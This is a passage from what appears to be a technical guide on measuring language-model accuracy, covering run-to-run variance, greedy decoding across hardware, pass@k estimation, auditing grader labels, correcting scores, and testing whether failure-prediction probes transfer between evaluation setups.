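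Potatmitis and colleagues also tried to reduce the variation. Better prompts and answer parsing raised average scores but left the spread between runs almost unchanged. More reasoning effort used more tokens without reliably improving quality or stability. Shifts that affected a whole run accounted for only about 1% of the variation in individual results. About a quarter of the variation was not explained by the task, question, system or other measured factors. Much of that remainder is probably the same system getting the same question right in one run and wrong in another. A run with a normal overall score can therefore contain many labels that would change in the next run.

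### Repeatable labels from greedy decoding

Greedy decoding, or temperature zero, makes the model choose the most likely token at every step, so in principle every run of a question produces the same trace and gets the same label. But that trace may not be typical of those the model produces when it samples.

Suppose a model starts a problem with method A 40% of the time and with methods B and C 30% of the time each. Method A always fails, and the other two always work. With ordinary sampling, the model solves the problem 60% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks A, so even a hundred greedy runs would all fail.

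*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* found this kind of false certainty on AIME 2024. At temperature zero, the model seemed to always solve or always fail questions that had mixed results at a temperature of 0.6. After one more training step, the result on at least one of these questions flipped.

Greedy labels may not even be repeatable on another machine. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order can depend on the type and number of processors and on how many requests the software handles together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the trace then differs.

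In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model's accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. The two models without long reasoning traces had standard deviations below 2 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, the same R1-distilled model's standard deviation across random seeds was 6.3 points. The two experiments used different settings, but greedy decoding on varied hardware was no steadier than sampling on fixed hardware.

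The variation on AIME disappeared with the more precise 32-bit format. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend 32-bit calculation for anyone who relies on a single greedy run, and several sampled runs for anyone who has the resources for them. Higher precision makes the greedy label reproducible, but that label doesn't measure how often the model succeeds when it samples.

The text changes much more often than the score. Du and Khan (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that switching between two 16-bit formats changed the greedy output on 49% to 100% of prompts across six models. When Verma changed only the software that computes attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, the text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. Many such changes leave the final answer the same, so evaluators should compare labels as well as text.

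Findings differ on how much temperature zero reduces the spread in scores. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* found steadier scores at zero, while Potatmitis and colleagues found about as much spread at zero as at 0.7. The first study ran open models on its own servers. The second tested reasoning strategies built on GPT-4.1 Nano, a commercial model whose provider controls the hardware and batching. Some of those strategies also include random steps.

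### Pass@k and questions that no attempt solves

Researchers often report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. For a question with success rate *p*, it is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A question with *p* = 0.1 has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@8 of 57%. Pass@8 is 100% minus the figure in the "wrong in all 8 runs" column.

Putting the measured rate *c*/*n* into this formula gives an estimate that is too low on average when *k* is above 1. The usual correction, which *QuestA* (2025) credits to Chen and colleagues (2021), is

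1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. It works out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contains at least one success. With 2 successes in 16 attempts, the corrected pass@8 is 76.7%, while the simple formula gives 65.6%. An unbiased estimate requires at least *k* attempts, as *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves.

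Whether a model counts as improved can depend on whether it is scored by pass@1 or pass@*k*. Verma's other book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, usually raises pass@1 but can lower pass@*k*, because the model repeats its best approach more often and tries unusual ones less. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found no consistent drop in pass@*k*, but the gains were smaller than on pass@1. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR beat the model it was trained from by 9.0 points on pass@1 but by only 0.2 points on pass@10, so it had become more reliable without solving many more questions in ten tries.

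Some researchers use a large *k* to look for the limits of a model's ability. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) calls problems with no success in *k* attempts "*k*-rollout Unsolvable Problems" and treats them as a practical measure of those limits. This is useful for comparing two models at the same *k*, but "unsolvable" is too strong, because even if all *k* attempts fail, the chance of success on each attempt, *p*, could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), using a 95% confidence limit.

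| Attempts, all failed | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---:|---:|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |

The limit keeps falling but never reaches zero. A model that solves a question once in a thousand attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing it 1,024 times in a row. The corrected pass@*k* formula doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because it returns exactly zero whenever every attempt has failed.

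Researchers do find rare successes when they run many attempts. Wang had about 1,000 attempts per question from each model on MATH-500, and even the weak models had success rates above zero on most of the questions they usually failed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models without reinforcement learning already produced correct outputs within 128 or 1,024 attempts. However, running more attempts still tests a model under only one setup.

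Guessing also inflates pass@*k*. Eight random guesses on a four-option question have a 90% chance of including the right answer. Pass@*k* is more informative for tasks such as programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes good tests.

### Choosing a rule for the purpose

The best way to report accuracy is to average all the attempts without first turning each question into a single label. The report should give the number of runs and the standard deviation between them, with at least ten runs on a benchmark as small as AIME. Extra runs reduce only the noise from sampling answers. Another 30 questions of the same kind might be easier or harder, and under Wang's Beta distribution this adds a standard error of about 6 points for a model that scores 40%, which only more questions can reduce.

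For routing, "wrong in most runs" is a reasonable default if the router needs a yes-or-no label. It makes sense to start with a few runs per question and spend the rest on questions with mixed results. If costs are known, the evaluator can do better by sending a question to the stronger model when

(*q* − *p*) × value of a right answer > extra cost,

where *q* is the stronger model's success rate. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and the stronger model costs 10 cents more. A question with *p* = 0.60 and *q* = 0.95 should go to the stronger model, even though the cheaper one usually gets it right. A question with *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.06 should stay with the cheaper model, because paying more would hardly help.

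The calculation changes if the deployed system makes several attempts and can reliably check them, for example by running a program's tests. In an example from Wang, model A has a 10% chance of solving each question on any attempt, while model B always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. With one attempt, B scores 50% and A scores 10%. With many attempts and a reliable checker, A approaches 100% and B stays at 50%. Pass@*k* is the right measure for such a system, with *k* set to the number of attempts it makes.

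For training a monitor, the evaluator should keep every result and choose the label according to what the monitor reads. A monitor that reads only the question should learn the failure rate, such as 5 out of 8, because a majority label would treat 5 failures and 8 failures the same. Single-run labels can also work if there are many questions, since their errors average out. With 8,000 attempts in total, one attempt at each of 8,000 questions may well train the monitor better than eight attempts at each of 1,000. A monitor that reads traces needs a separate label for each attempt, since a successful trace shouldn't count as a failure just because most other attempts at the question failed.

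Repeated runs are most valuable for the questions used to test the monitor. Suppose the model has a success rate of 0.9 on half of these questions and 0.1 on the other half, and a monitor that sees only the question predicts every success rate correctly. If each question is labeled from a single run, the monitor's expected AUROC is only 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the monitor ranks a random failure above a random success, counting ties as half, so a perfect ranking scores 1. With repeated runs, an evaluator can instead compare the monitor's predictions with the measured failure rates.

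## Auditing the failures and reporting the setup

Someone has to read the responses, because extra runs can't expose a broken extraction rule or a wrong reference answer. Auditing a few hundred responses can provide an estimate of how many failure labels are false and how much the score should change.

### How to check labels by hand

1. Before reading anything, write down what counts as a right answer. The rules should cover missing units, responses that give two answers, and responses such as "I don't know".
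2. Draw a random sample from each outcome category that the software can tell apart: marked correct, unfinished, no answer extracted, and extracted answer marked wrong. Record the random seed so that others can draw the same sample.
3. Shuffle the samples together and hide the automatic verdicts. A reader who knows that a pile contains only failures already knows the verdicts, so some responses marked correct have to be in the pile too.
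4. Read the raw text and write down the final answer that the response gives. Only then look at the reference answer and decide whether the two match. If they don't, check the reference as well.
5. Reveal the automatic verdict and note whether extraction, grading or the reference answer caused any disagreement.
6. Have a second person read some of the same responses, to find out how often people disagree.

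Sampling by category makes sure that someone reads the small categories, but the auditor then has to scale the results back up. In the invented setup A, 170 failures had an extracted answer that the grader marked wrong. The auditor can't tell in advance that 40 of these are rejected equivalents. Suppose the auditor reads 30 responses from each failure category:

| Category (invented figures) | Failures | Read | False failures found | Estimated false failures |
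|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfinished | 150 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| No answer extracted | 60 | 30 | 22 | 44 |
| Extracted answer marked wrong | 170 | 30 | 7 | 40 |
| Total | 380 | 90 | 29 | 84 |

The estimate is 84 false failures out of 380, or 22%. Dividing 29 by 90 would give 32%, which is too high because responses without an extracted answer make up a third of the sample but only 16% of the failures.

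Published audits tend to follow some of these steps and skip others. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, had a person review 64 model outputs, 48 originally marked incorrect and 16 marked correct. But the reviewer could see the model-assisted annotations being checked, which makes it easier to agree with a mistake. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), on a system for analysing brain scans, drew a random 20% of its automatic verdicts with a recorded seed and confirmed 261 of the 272 (96%) by hand. Most of the sample came from one benchmark, though, and another contributed only 12 items. All 12 verdicts were right, but with so few items, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is still 22%.

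Reading only the suspicious cases takes less work, but it shows what goes wrong and not how often. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which studies models that judge other models' answers, notes this limitation of its own targeted review.

### Two audits that screened the cases first

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether a reasoning model's answers to factual questions were right. Another model, Qwen3-32B, produced the labels by extracting and grading the answers. To check the grading, they sampled 200 graded answers and flagged suspicious ones by string matching. They then read all 34 flagged cases and 10 of the others.

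| Measure | By string matching | After human review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extraction accuracy | 92.0% (184 of 200) | 99.5% (199 of 200) |
| Grading accuracy | 93.8% (181 of 193) | 99.5% (198 of 199) |
| Grading precision | 83.1% | 98.7% (77 of 78) |
| Grading recall | 100% | 100% (77 of 77) |

The grading denominators changed because the review changed which responses counted as having an answer to grade. The paper gives no denominator for the 83.1%, but 59 of 71 fits the other figures in that column.

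The string-matching pre-screen flagged about one in six accepted answers as possibly wrong, but 18 of the 19 flagged cases were false alarms. In those cases, the answer was more specific than the reference, used a name missing from the list of accepted names, or differed by an accent. In the one real error, the grader treated two different World Cup stadiums as the same place. The apparent extraction failures were also mostly false alarms. Ten of the apparently missing answers came from responses in which the model had declined to answer, and the extractor missed only one answer that a response contained.

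The evidence for the 100% recall is weaker. If the grader rejects a correct answer because of its wording, string matching will probably reject it too. The two methods then agree, so the case isn't flagged, and humans reviewed only 10 unflagged cases.

A second check by Xi and colleagues fills much of this gap. They took 500 random rows from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and read all 214 in which the extracted answer didn't exactly match an accepted one. They confirmed the grading of 210 and found one clear false failure, caused by a faulty reference answer. The model answered about 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so about 135 of the 500 rows should be failures, which puts the rate of clear false failures under 1%.

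Correcting the two wrong labels raised the probe's AUROC only from 0.9621 to 0.9624. Xi and colleagues still warn that the grader and the probe may make mistakes on the same questions, such as those about obscure people or places. A low error rate can't rule this out, and shared errors would make the probe look more accurate than it is.

*LogicSkills* had GPT-4o check 100 of its own extractions, taken from all task types and from both correct and incorrect responses. GPT-4o flagged five. A person then read those five and a random 10 of the other 95, and found one clear error and one borderline case. In the other three flagged cases, the response contradicted itself and the extractor's reading was reasonable. The reported accuracy of 98% to 99% is based on this check.

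That figure assumes that the 85 extractions nobody read were right. A model that misses a late change of answer while extracting may miss it again while checking, so its approval of its own extractions is weak evidence. The human check covered only 10 approved cases, and finding no errors in 10 is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of a large pool of unflagged cases are wrong, an auditor has to read 59 of them without finding an error.

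A different model makes a better checker, but it can share the first model's mistakes. It is most useful for flagging questions for people to review. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions, each with its reference answer and several models' responses. Human reviewers found about 30 of the questions invalid. About 28 of those had grading problems, and about two had ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer.

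### Correcting the score

The auditor can use the results to correct the failure rate:

true failure rate = *f*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *f*)*b*,

where *f* is the labelled failure rate, *a* is the share of labelled failures that were right, and *b* is the share of labelled successes that were wrong. The term *f*(1 − *a*) keeps the real failures, and (1 − *f*)*b* adds those that the grader missed.

Suppose an auditor of setup A reads a simple random sample of 100 of the 380 failures and finds that 22 are false. A simple random sample needs no scaling by category, so the estimate of *a* is 22%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 31%. If *b* is zero, the true failure rate is 0.38 × 0.78, or 29.6%, and accuracy rises from 62.0% to about 70.4%. Across the interval for *a*, the corrected accuracy ranges from about 67.7% to 73.8%.

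Setting *b* to zero without checking is risky because most of the labels are successes. If the auditor reads 60 successes and finds no errors, *b* could still be 4.9%, which would lower the corrected accuracy by 3 points. If *b* were 13.5%, the two kinds of error would cancel and the original accuracy of 62% would be correct, although many individual labels would be wrong.

The formula corrects the score but not the labels. Of the 280 failures that nobody read, about 62 are probably false, and the audit doesn't show which. To repair labels for training a monitor, the evaluator has to find the cause of the errors, fix the extraction rule or grader, and rerun it on all the stored responses. The evaluator then has to audit a new sample, because the fix may have introduced new errors.

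The rates *a* and *b* apply only to the model, questions and setup that the auditor sampled, and they change with the model's accuracy. When the audit comes from other data, researchers often use the Rogan–Gladen correction, which statisticians developed for imperfect tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model-based graders and supplies a confidence interval. In terms of failures, it is

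true failure rate = (*f* + *s* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1),

where *s* is the share of right answers that the grader marks correct and *t* is the share of real failures that it labels as failures. In the example, *s* is 88.1% and *t* is 100%, and the result is again 29.6%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes this correction and a second one, which averages the failure rate people find under each automatic label. With only two labels, the second correction is the formula with *a* and *b*. The Rogan–Gladen correction carries over to new data more easily because *s* and *t* don't depend directly on how many answers are right. But *s* can still change, as Huang and colleagues found when they graded stronger models.

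Correcting a score can also leave it too uncertain to use. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the difference between two test conditions. The difference was 11.3 percentage points under the automatic scorer and 3.2 points after correction, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so the data couldn't show whether the conditions differed. A larger audit would narrow the interval, but the result would still depend on the assumption that the 288 audited rows were representative of the 300 cases in the comparison.

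### What a report has to state

Reproducing a set of labels requires the details of every step that can change a label. The evaluation software Inspect saves many of these details automatically. The right-hand column follows UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference page for Inspect's log format.

| What the report should state | What Inspect records |
|---|---|
| Dataset version, question IDs and any excluded questions | Dataset name, location and question IDs |
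| Exact model version, provider and test dates | Model name, start time and end time |
| Full prompt, including any answer options | The input and options for each question |
| Token limit, what it covers, effort level, and how unfinished answers count | The token limit, the requested effort, and any limit that stopped the attempt |
| Sampling settings, number of runs, and the rule for combining them | The requested settings, number of runs and combining rule |
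| Software versions and, for greedy decoding, hardware and number format | Package versions and the exact version of the code, but no dedicated field for hardware |
| Extraction rule, any fallback, and which text it reads | The scorer's name and settings, and the extracted answer if the scorer returns it |
| Grader, its prompt, the reference answers, and how cheating counts | The scorer's name and settings, with the reference answer and score for each attempt |
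| Number of attempts in each outcome category | The scores, from which someone has to count the categories |
| Audit sample sizes, whether readers saw the verdicts, and the errors found | Any changed scores |

A custom scorer that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" leaves the extracted answer out of the log, so UK AISI's *Log Viewer* advises including the answer and the text it came from. A reader can then tell whether the software found no answer or found "1,242" and failed to match it with "1242.00". When a reviewer changes a score, Inspect keeps the old value with the reviewer's name and reason, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. Inspect can also export a run's configuration so that someone else can repeat it.

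The settings an evaluator requests can differ from the ones the model uses. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a temperature setting, so Inspect drops it and issues a warning. An evaluator who copies "temperature 0" from their own configuration into the report would be describing a setting that never reached the model. By default, Inspect saves the first few raw requests to each model, which is enough to check what it sent. But these requests can't show whether the provider changed a setting after receiving them. For example, UK AISI notes that DeepSeek V4 Pro currently handles low-effort requests at high effort.

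Other evaluation programs also save much of the evidence an auditor needs. lm-evaluation-harness saves every model output by default, according to its *entry points* page. Hugging Face's Lighteval stores each output and its scores, along with the prompt and verdict of any model-based grader, according to the *Lighteval documentation*.

System cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models, are for general readers and give fewer details of this kind. *Section 6*, an outside summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists the standard configuration as maximum effort, default sampling, an average of five trials and up to a million tokens of context, but doesn't give the sampling temperature. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes the grader prompt for one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus. Stated settings can also be wrong at first. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), an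 unofficial copy of that model's card, includes a correction from "max" to "high" for the effort level at which the model did best on a business simulation.

The card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows why a report should also explain how it corrects labels. After publication, Anthropic improved its method for detecting unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. In the single-agent version, the new method flagged three more answers. Anthropic marked them incorrect without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent version, it flagged 11. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and the model answered eight correctly, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 incorrect without rerunning them, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%.

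## Testing whether labels and monitors transfer to another setup

People often go on using failure labels after the setup that produced them has changed. A company may train a monitor on failures under a 4,000-token limit and later raise the limit, or a benchmark's owner may correct its reference answers. Setup transfer means that the labels or the monitor remain accurate under the new setup. Checking it takes three separate tests:

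- Do setups A and B give the same questions the same labels?
- Does a monitor trained on A's labels predict B's labels?
- Does the monitor still work on questions that were not in its training data?

Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the others. A monitor can still rank questions fairly well when many labels change, and it can look accurate on familiar questions because it has memorised which ones are hard.

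### The same 1,000 questions under setup B

In the invented example, setup A has a 4,000-token limit, strict extraction and exact-match grading. Suppose setup B has a 32,000-token limit, more tolerant extraction and grading that accepts equivalent answers. To limit random variation between runs, the evaluator continues the 150 unfinished traces from where they stopped and regrades the other 850 stored responses.

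| Outcome under setup A (invented figures) | Questions | Solved under B | Failed under B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marked correct | 620 | 610 | 10 |
| Unfinished answer | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Finished, no answer extracted | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Equivalent answer rejected | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| Total | 1,000 | 795 | 205 |

The score rises from 62% under A to 79.5% under B. The two setups share 195 failures, while 185 questions fail only under A and 10 only under B. Those 10 are wrong answers that A had marked correct, for example because a stray letter matched the reference. The labels agree on 805 of the 1,000 questions, but B marks almost half of A's failures correct.

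A monitor that predicts A's labels perfectly would catch 195 of B's 205 failures (95%), but it would also flag 185 of the 795 questions that the model solves under B (23%). Its AUROC on B's labels would be 0.86. If a company used this monitor to decide which questions to send to a more expensive model, 49% of the questions sent would be ones that the cheaper model solves under B.

A monitor that flagged every question would catch 100% of the failures, so the 95% is not enough to judge this one. Any report of a transfer test needs both the share of failures the monitor catches and the share of solved questions it flags.

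Changing one part of the setup at a time also shows how many labels each part changes. With A's token limit but B's extraction and grading, the model would solve 695 questions, so 95 of the 195 changed labels come from regrading alone and the other 100 from the extra tokens.

### Designing the comparison

How much the evaluator has to rerun depends on what differs between the setups.

| Difference between A and B | What to do |
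|---|---|
| Extraction rule, grader or reference answers | Regrade the stored traces |
| Lower token limit, not mentioned in the prompt | Cut the stored traces at the lower limit |
| Higher token limit | Generate again, or continue the unfinished traces |
| Prompt, announced limit, effort level or sampling settings | Generate again |

A long run cut at *N* tokens can stand in for a run capped at *N*, because its first *N* tokens have exactly the same distribution as the capped run. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), which studies how further training can damage reasoning models, relies on this.

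If setup B needs fresh runs, the evaluator should also rerun setup A as a baseline. By Wang's rule of thumb, chance alone would change about 236 labels between two runs of A, more than the 195 that change in the example. The direction of the changes helps separate chance from the effect of the setup. Chance would turn about 118 failures into successes and about as many successes into failures, whereas the switch to B produces 185 changes in one direction and 10 in the other. Regrading stored traces avoids this variation between runs, though a model-based grader may grade the same trace inconsistently and need a second pass.

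All attempts at the same question should go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise a probe can score well by remembering questions from training. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tested a linear probe on 5,632 attempts at 22 problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Within a problem, the probe was no better than chance at telling successful attempts from failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.496 or 0.515 depending on how the problems were weighted. The result was the same at each of ten points in the first 512 tokens. The probe had learned which problems were hard.

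A bad split between training and test data can distort a detailed result while barely changing the overall score. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tests a probe that reads the hidden states (the internal activations computed as a model processes text) of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to predict whether a trace ends in a right answer. When the researchers split the data by trace, 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with a training trace. The AUROC was 0.817 for both models, barely above the 0.814 and 0.809 they got when splitting by problem. But for the smaller model, the estimate of how much more often the probe missed traces that went wrong partway than traces that another attempt could have fixed was 8.5 percentage points when splitting by trace and 3.7 when splitting by problem.

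The most informative comparison is with a second monitor, trained on B's labels for the same training questions. Suppose the monitor trained on A's labels has an AUROC of about 0.80 on B's labels for the test questions. That score alone doesn't show whether training on B's labels would do better. If the second monitor also scores about 0.80, A's labels work as well as B's for training, and B's failures are hard to predict. If it scores 0.92, it's worth collecting new labels.

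Changing the setup can also change the monitor's input. A monitor given only the question gets the same input under both setups if the prompt is the same, so only the labels change. A monitor given traces may have been trained only on text up to token 4,000 and then be tested on text at token 20,000. Testing it on B's traces both in full and cut at 4,000 tokens would show how much of any drop in performance comes from the unfamiliar text.

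These comparisons need a fair number of questions. If the evaluator holds out 200 of the 1,000, only about 41 of them will fail under B, and an AUROC of 0.80 will have a standard error of about 0.04. The evaluator can use all 205 failures by rotating the held-out group, so that each question gets a prediction from a monitor that wasn't trained on it.

### What random label errors do to AUROC

If label errors are random, a simple formula gives their effect on a monitor's AUROC. Here, B's labels count as the truth and A's as a noisy copy. As in the correction for audited scores, *a* is the share of A's failures that B solves (185/380, or 48.7%), and *b* is the share of A's successes that B fails (10/620, or 1.6%).

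AUROC on A's labels compares a random labelled failure with a random labelled success, and such a pair can be any of four things:

| Labelled failure is really | Labelled success is really | Probability of this pair | Chance that the labelled failure scores higher |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A failure | A success | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | Clean AUROC |
| A failure | A failure | (1 − *a*)*b* | 1/2 |
| A success | A success | *a*(1 − *b*) | 1/2 |
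| A success | A failure | *ab* | 1 − clean AUROC |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

AUROC on noisy labels − 0.5 = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (clean AUROC − 0.5).

With the example's error rates, the factor 1 − *a* − *b* is 0.497. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 on B's labels would score only about 0.70 on A's, because nearly half of the pairs compare two questions that B solves.

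The table assumes that mislabelled successes get the same range of scores as other successes, and that mislabelled failures get the same range as other failures. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) states this assumption explicitly and defines the two error rates in the same way. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) gives an equivalent relation for the loss that a monitor minimises in training.

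*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) concludes from this kind of analysis that one can train for the best AUROC without knowing the error rates. As long as *a* + *b* is below 1, a better ranking on the true labels is also a better ranking on the noisy ones, so the best monitor for A's labels is also the best for B's. Training on noisy labels does require more data. In the 2019 paper on keywords, the bound on how far a trained monitor can fall short of the best one grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a* − *b*), which is about 2 here.

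The predicted probabilities don't transfer as well. Setup A fails 23% of the questions that B solves and 95% of those that B fails. If the errors are random, a well-calibrated monitor trained on A will predict a 23% chance of failure for a question that B always solves, and a 50% chance for one that fails under B only 37% of the time. A company using B that flags everything above 50% will therefore flag too many questions. Choosing a new threshold using a few hundred of B's labels would fix this without retraining the monitor.

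### Why errors from truncation aren't random

A model is more likely to run out of tokens on some questions than on others, because output length depends on the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) measured output length for gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics problems. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, outputs were longer on problems that people find harder and shorter on problems that the model usually solves. The link was stronger at higher effort. A 4,000-token limit therefore mostly causes failures on hard but solvable questions rather than easy ones.

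The 100 questions that the model answers correctly only with setup B's extra tokens tend to look difficult, so a monitor trained on setup A's labels will probably score them much like real failures. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) deals with label errors like these, whose probability varies from one example to the next.

Suppose the monitor can't distinguish A's false failures from its real ones at all, and has an AUROC of 0.90 on A's labels. The same formula then applies in the other direction, from A's labels to B's. A marks 4.9% of B's 205 failures as successes and 23.3% of B's 795 successes as failures, so the factor is 0.718 and the AUROC on B's labels is about 0.79. The monitor therefore looks better on A's labels than it is, whereas it looked worse when the errors were random.

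| What the monitor's scores depend on | AUROC on A's labels | AUROC on B's labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whether B fails the question | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Whether A fails the question | 0.90 | 0.79 |

More training data helps to average out random errors, but if the errors follow a pattern, the extra data only makes the monitor better at predicting that pattern.

An evaluator can check for this before testing the monitor on B by putting an audit's estimates of *a* and *b* into the formula. If A's errors were random, even a perfect predictor of B's outcomes would have an AUROC of only 0.75 on A's labels. A monitor that clearly beats 0.75 must therefore be predicting some of the errors.

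Extraction and grading errors also depend on the question. A grader that can't match equivalent formulas, for example, will make that mistake only on questions whose answers are formulas. An experiment by Subhnil and colleagues suggests that classifiers may learn such patterns. They trained a classifier on the model's internal activations to separate two kinds of failed problem, and compared it with baselines that used only inputs such as the question text and the trace text. They then removed problems with suspect labels (1,294 of 6,372 for the larger model). The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.721 to 0.700, while the best baseline's fell further, from 0.666 to 0.617.

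So the suspect problems had been helping the baselines. This may be because the question text reveals which problems the grader gets wrong, or because it identifies some of the problems that really are too hard for the model. The researchers point out that their analysis can't separate these explanations.

### Evidence from corrected labels

Subhnil and colleagues also come close to a direct test of transfer between graders. They sampled 144,000 traces from each of their two models, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, and trained their probes on the stored labels. Some labels wrongly marked correct answers as failures. For example, the grader rejected "true" where the reference was "yes", and mishandled true-or-false questions whose reference answer was a letter. The researchers corrected these labels and rescored the same probes without retraining them.

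The results changed very little. The AUROC for predicting right and wrong answers rose by at most 0.004. The largest change in any reported quantity was for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose probe missed 77.9% of "capability gaps", down from 79.7%. The paper uses this term for failed traces whose sampled continuations never reliably reached the right answer, even when sampled from the start.

This is good news for the probe's overall ranking, but the correction must have removed at least 8% of this group. With fewer removals, the rate could not have fallen that far, even if the probe had missed every removed trace. If a similar share of all the failure labels was false and the errors were random, the formula predicts that AUROC would rise by more than 0.02. It rose much less, which suggests that the probe scored many of the mislabelled right answers more like failures than like ordinary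 right answers. The probe was trained on those labels, so it may have learned that yes-or-no questions tend to be marked wrong. Training a probe on the corrected labels would test this, but the paper doesn't report one.

The stored labels also counted answers as wrong when the grader couldn't parse them. Among traces that the researchers had classed as unrecoverable from the start or from some later step, this affected 2,853 from the smaller model and 2,994 from the larger one. Removing them didn't change the main finding that the probe misses these two kinds of failure more often than failures that another attempt could fix. However, this finding only concerns the order of the miss rates, which can stay the same even when many labels are wrong.

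A change of grader can alter far more labels than this. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning*, tested a program that monitors a small model for repetition and uncertainty, and makes it back up and try again. Their main method for grading its answers to Omni-MATH problems used exact matching and simple rules, with a Gemini model for the remaining cases. They also graded the answers with Omni-Judge, which Ballon and colleagues found to be wrong in nearly all of its disagreements with GPT-5 mini.

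The two grading methods agreed on only 70.5% of 3,332 answers. The model's accuracy without the program was 16.7% by one method and 35.6% by the other. If one method were just more lenient, the labels would differ on about 19% of answers rather than 30%, so each method probably accepted some answers that the other rejected. Yet the program's effect on accuracy was −0.07 points under both. Either method can therefore be used to test whether the program helps, but the choice between them would change about three in ten of the labels used to train a monitor.

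### Labels that depend on the number of attempts

Labeling the types of failure requires its own setup. To decide whether a failed trace was recoverable, Subhnil and colleagues restarted the model from various points in the trace and counted how often it reached the right answer. In one collection they used 4 restarts per point, rising to 8 at selected points, and in the other they used 8 and 16.

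In the smaller collection, 818 traces were labelled as recoverable at first and unrecoverable from partway through. The larger collection included 815 of these same traces, unchanged, but 84 of them (about 10%) were labelled differently there, 76 as unrecoverable from the start and 8 as recoverable throughout. The 10% figure is not an overall disagreement rate, because it excludes traces that had one of the other two labels in the smaller collection.

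The definition of "unrecoverable" also changes with the number of restarts. A point counts as unrecoverable when the success rate there and at every later point checked is at most 10%. This allows no successes at each point with 4 or 8 restarts, but one with 16. One restart in each set uses greedy decoding and the rest use sampling, so the greedy result also carries more weight when there are fewer restarts.

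The original traces could use about 16,000 tokens, but each restart was limited to 4,096. A model that was on the right track but needed another 6,000 tokens would have looked stuck. The token limit may therefore have caused some of the failures labeled "capability gaps", and the researchers warn that the failure types depend on these limits.

### The missing test across token budgets

No published experiment seems to have trained a monitor on labels from one token budget and tested it on labels from another, though a few results come close.

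*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) gave 11 models the same prompt twice, with limits of 1,500 and 8,000 output tokens, and checked whether each returned valid JSON, a structured text format. Eight models hit the lower limit and returned invalid output, but all eight succeeded with the higher one. The other three succeeded both times. The token limit can therefore determine whether a model is counted as failing, though the test used only one prompt, and valid JSON can still contain a wrong answer.

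A larger token budget doesn't always rescue a failing model. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* describes models that lost about 70 percentage points of accuracy after being trained repeatedly on the same solutions and then briefly on answers alone. Quadrupling the token budget recovered little of the loss. The share of unfinished answers that a new budget will rescue, two-thirds in the invented example, therefore has to be measured for each model.

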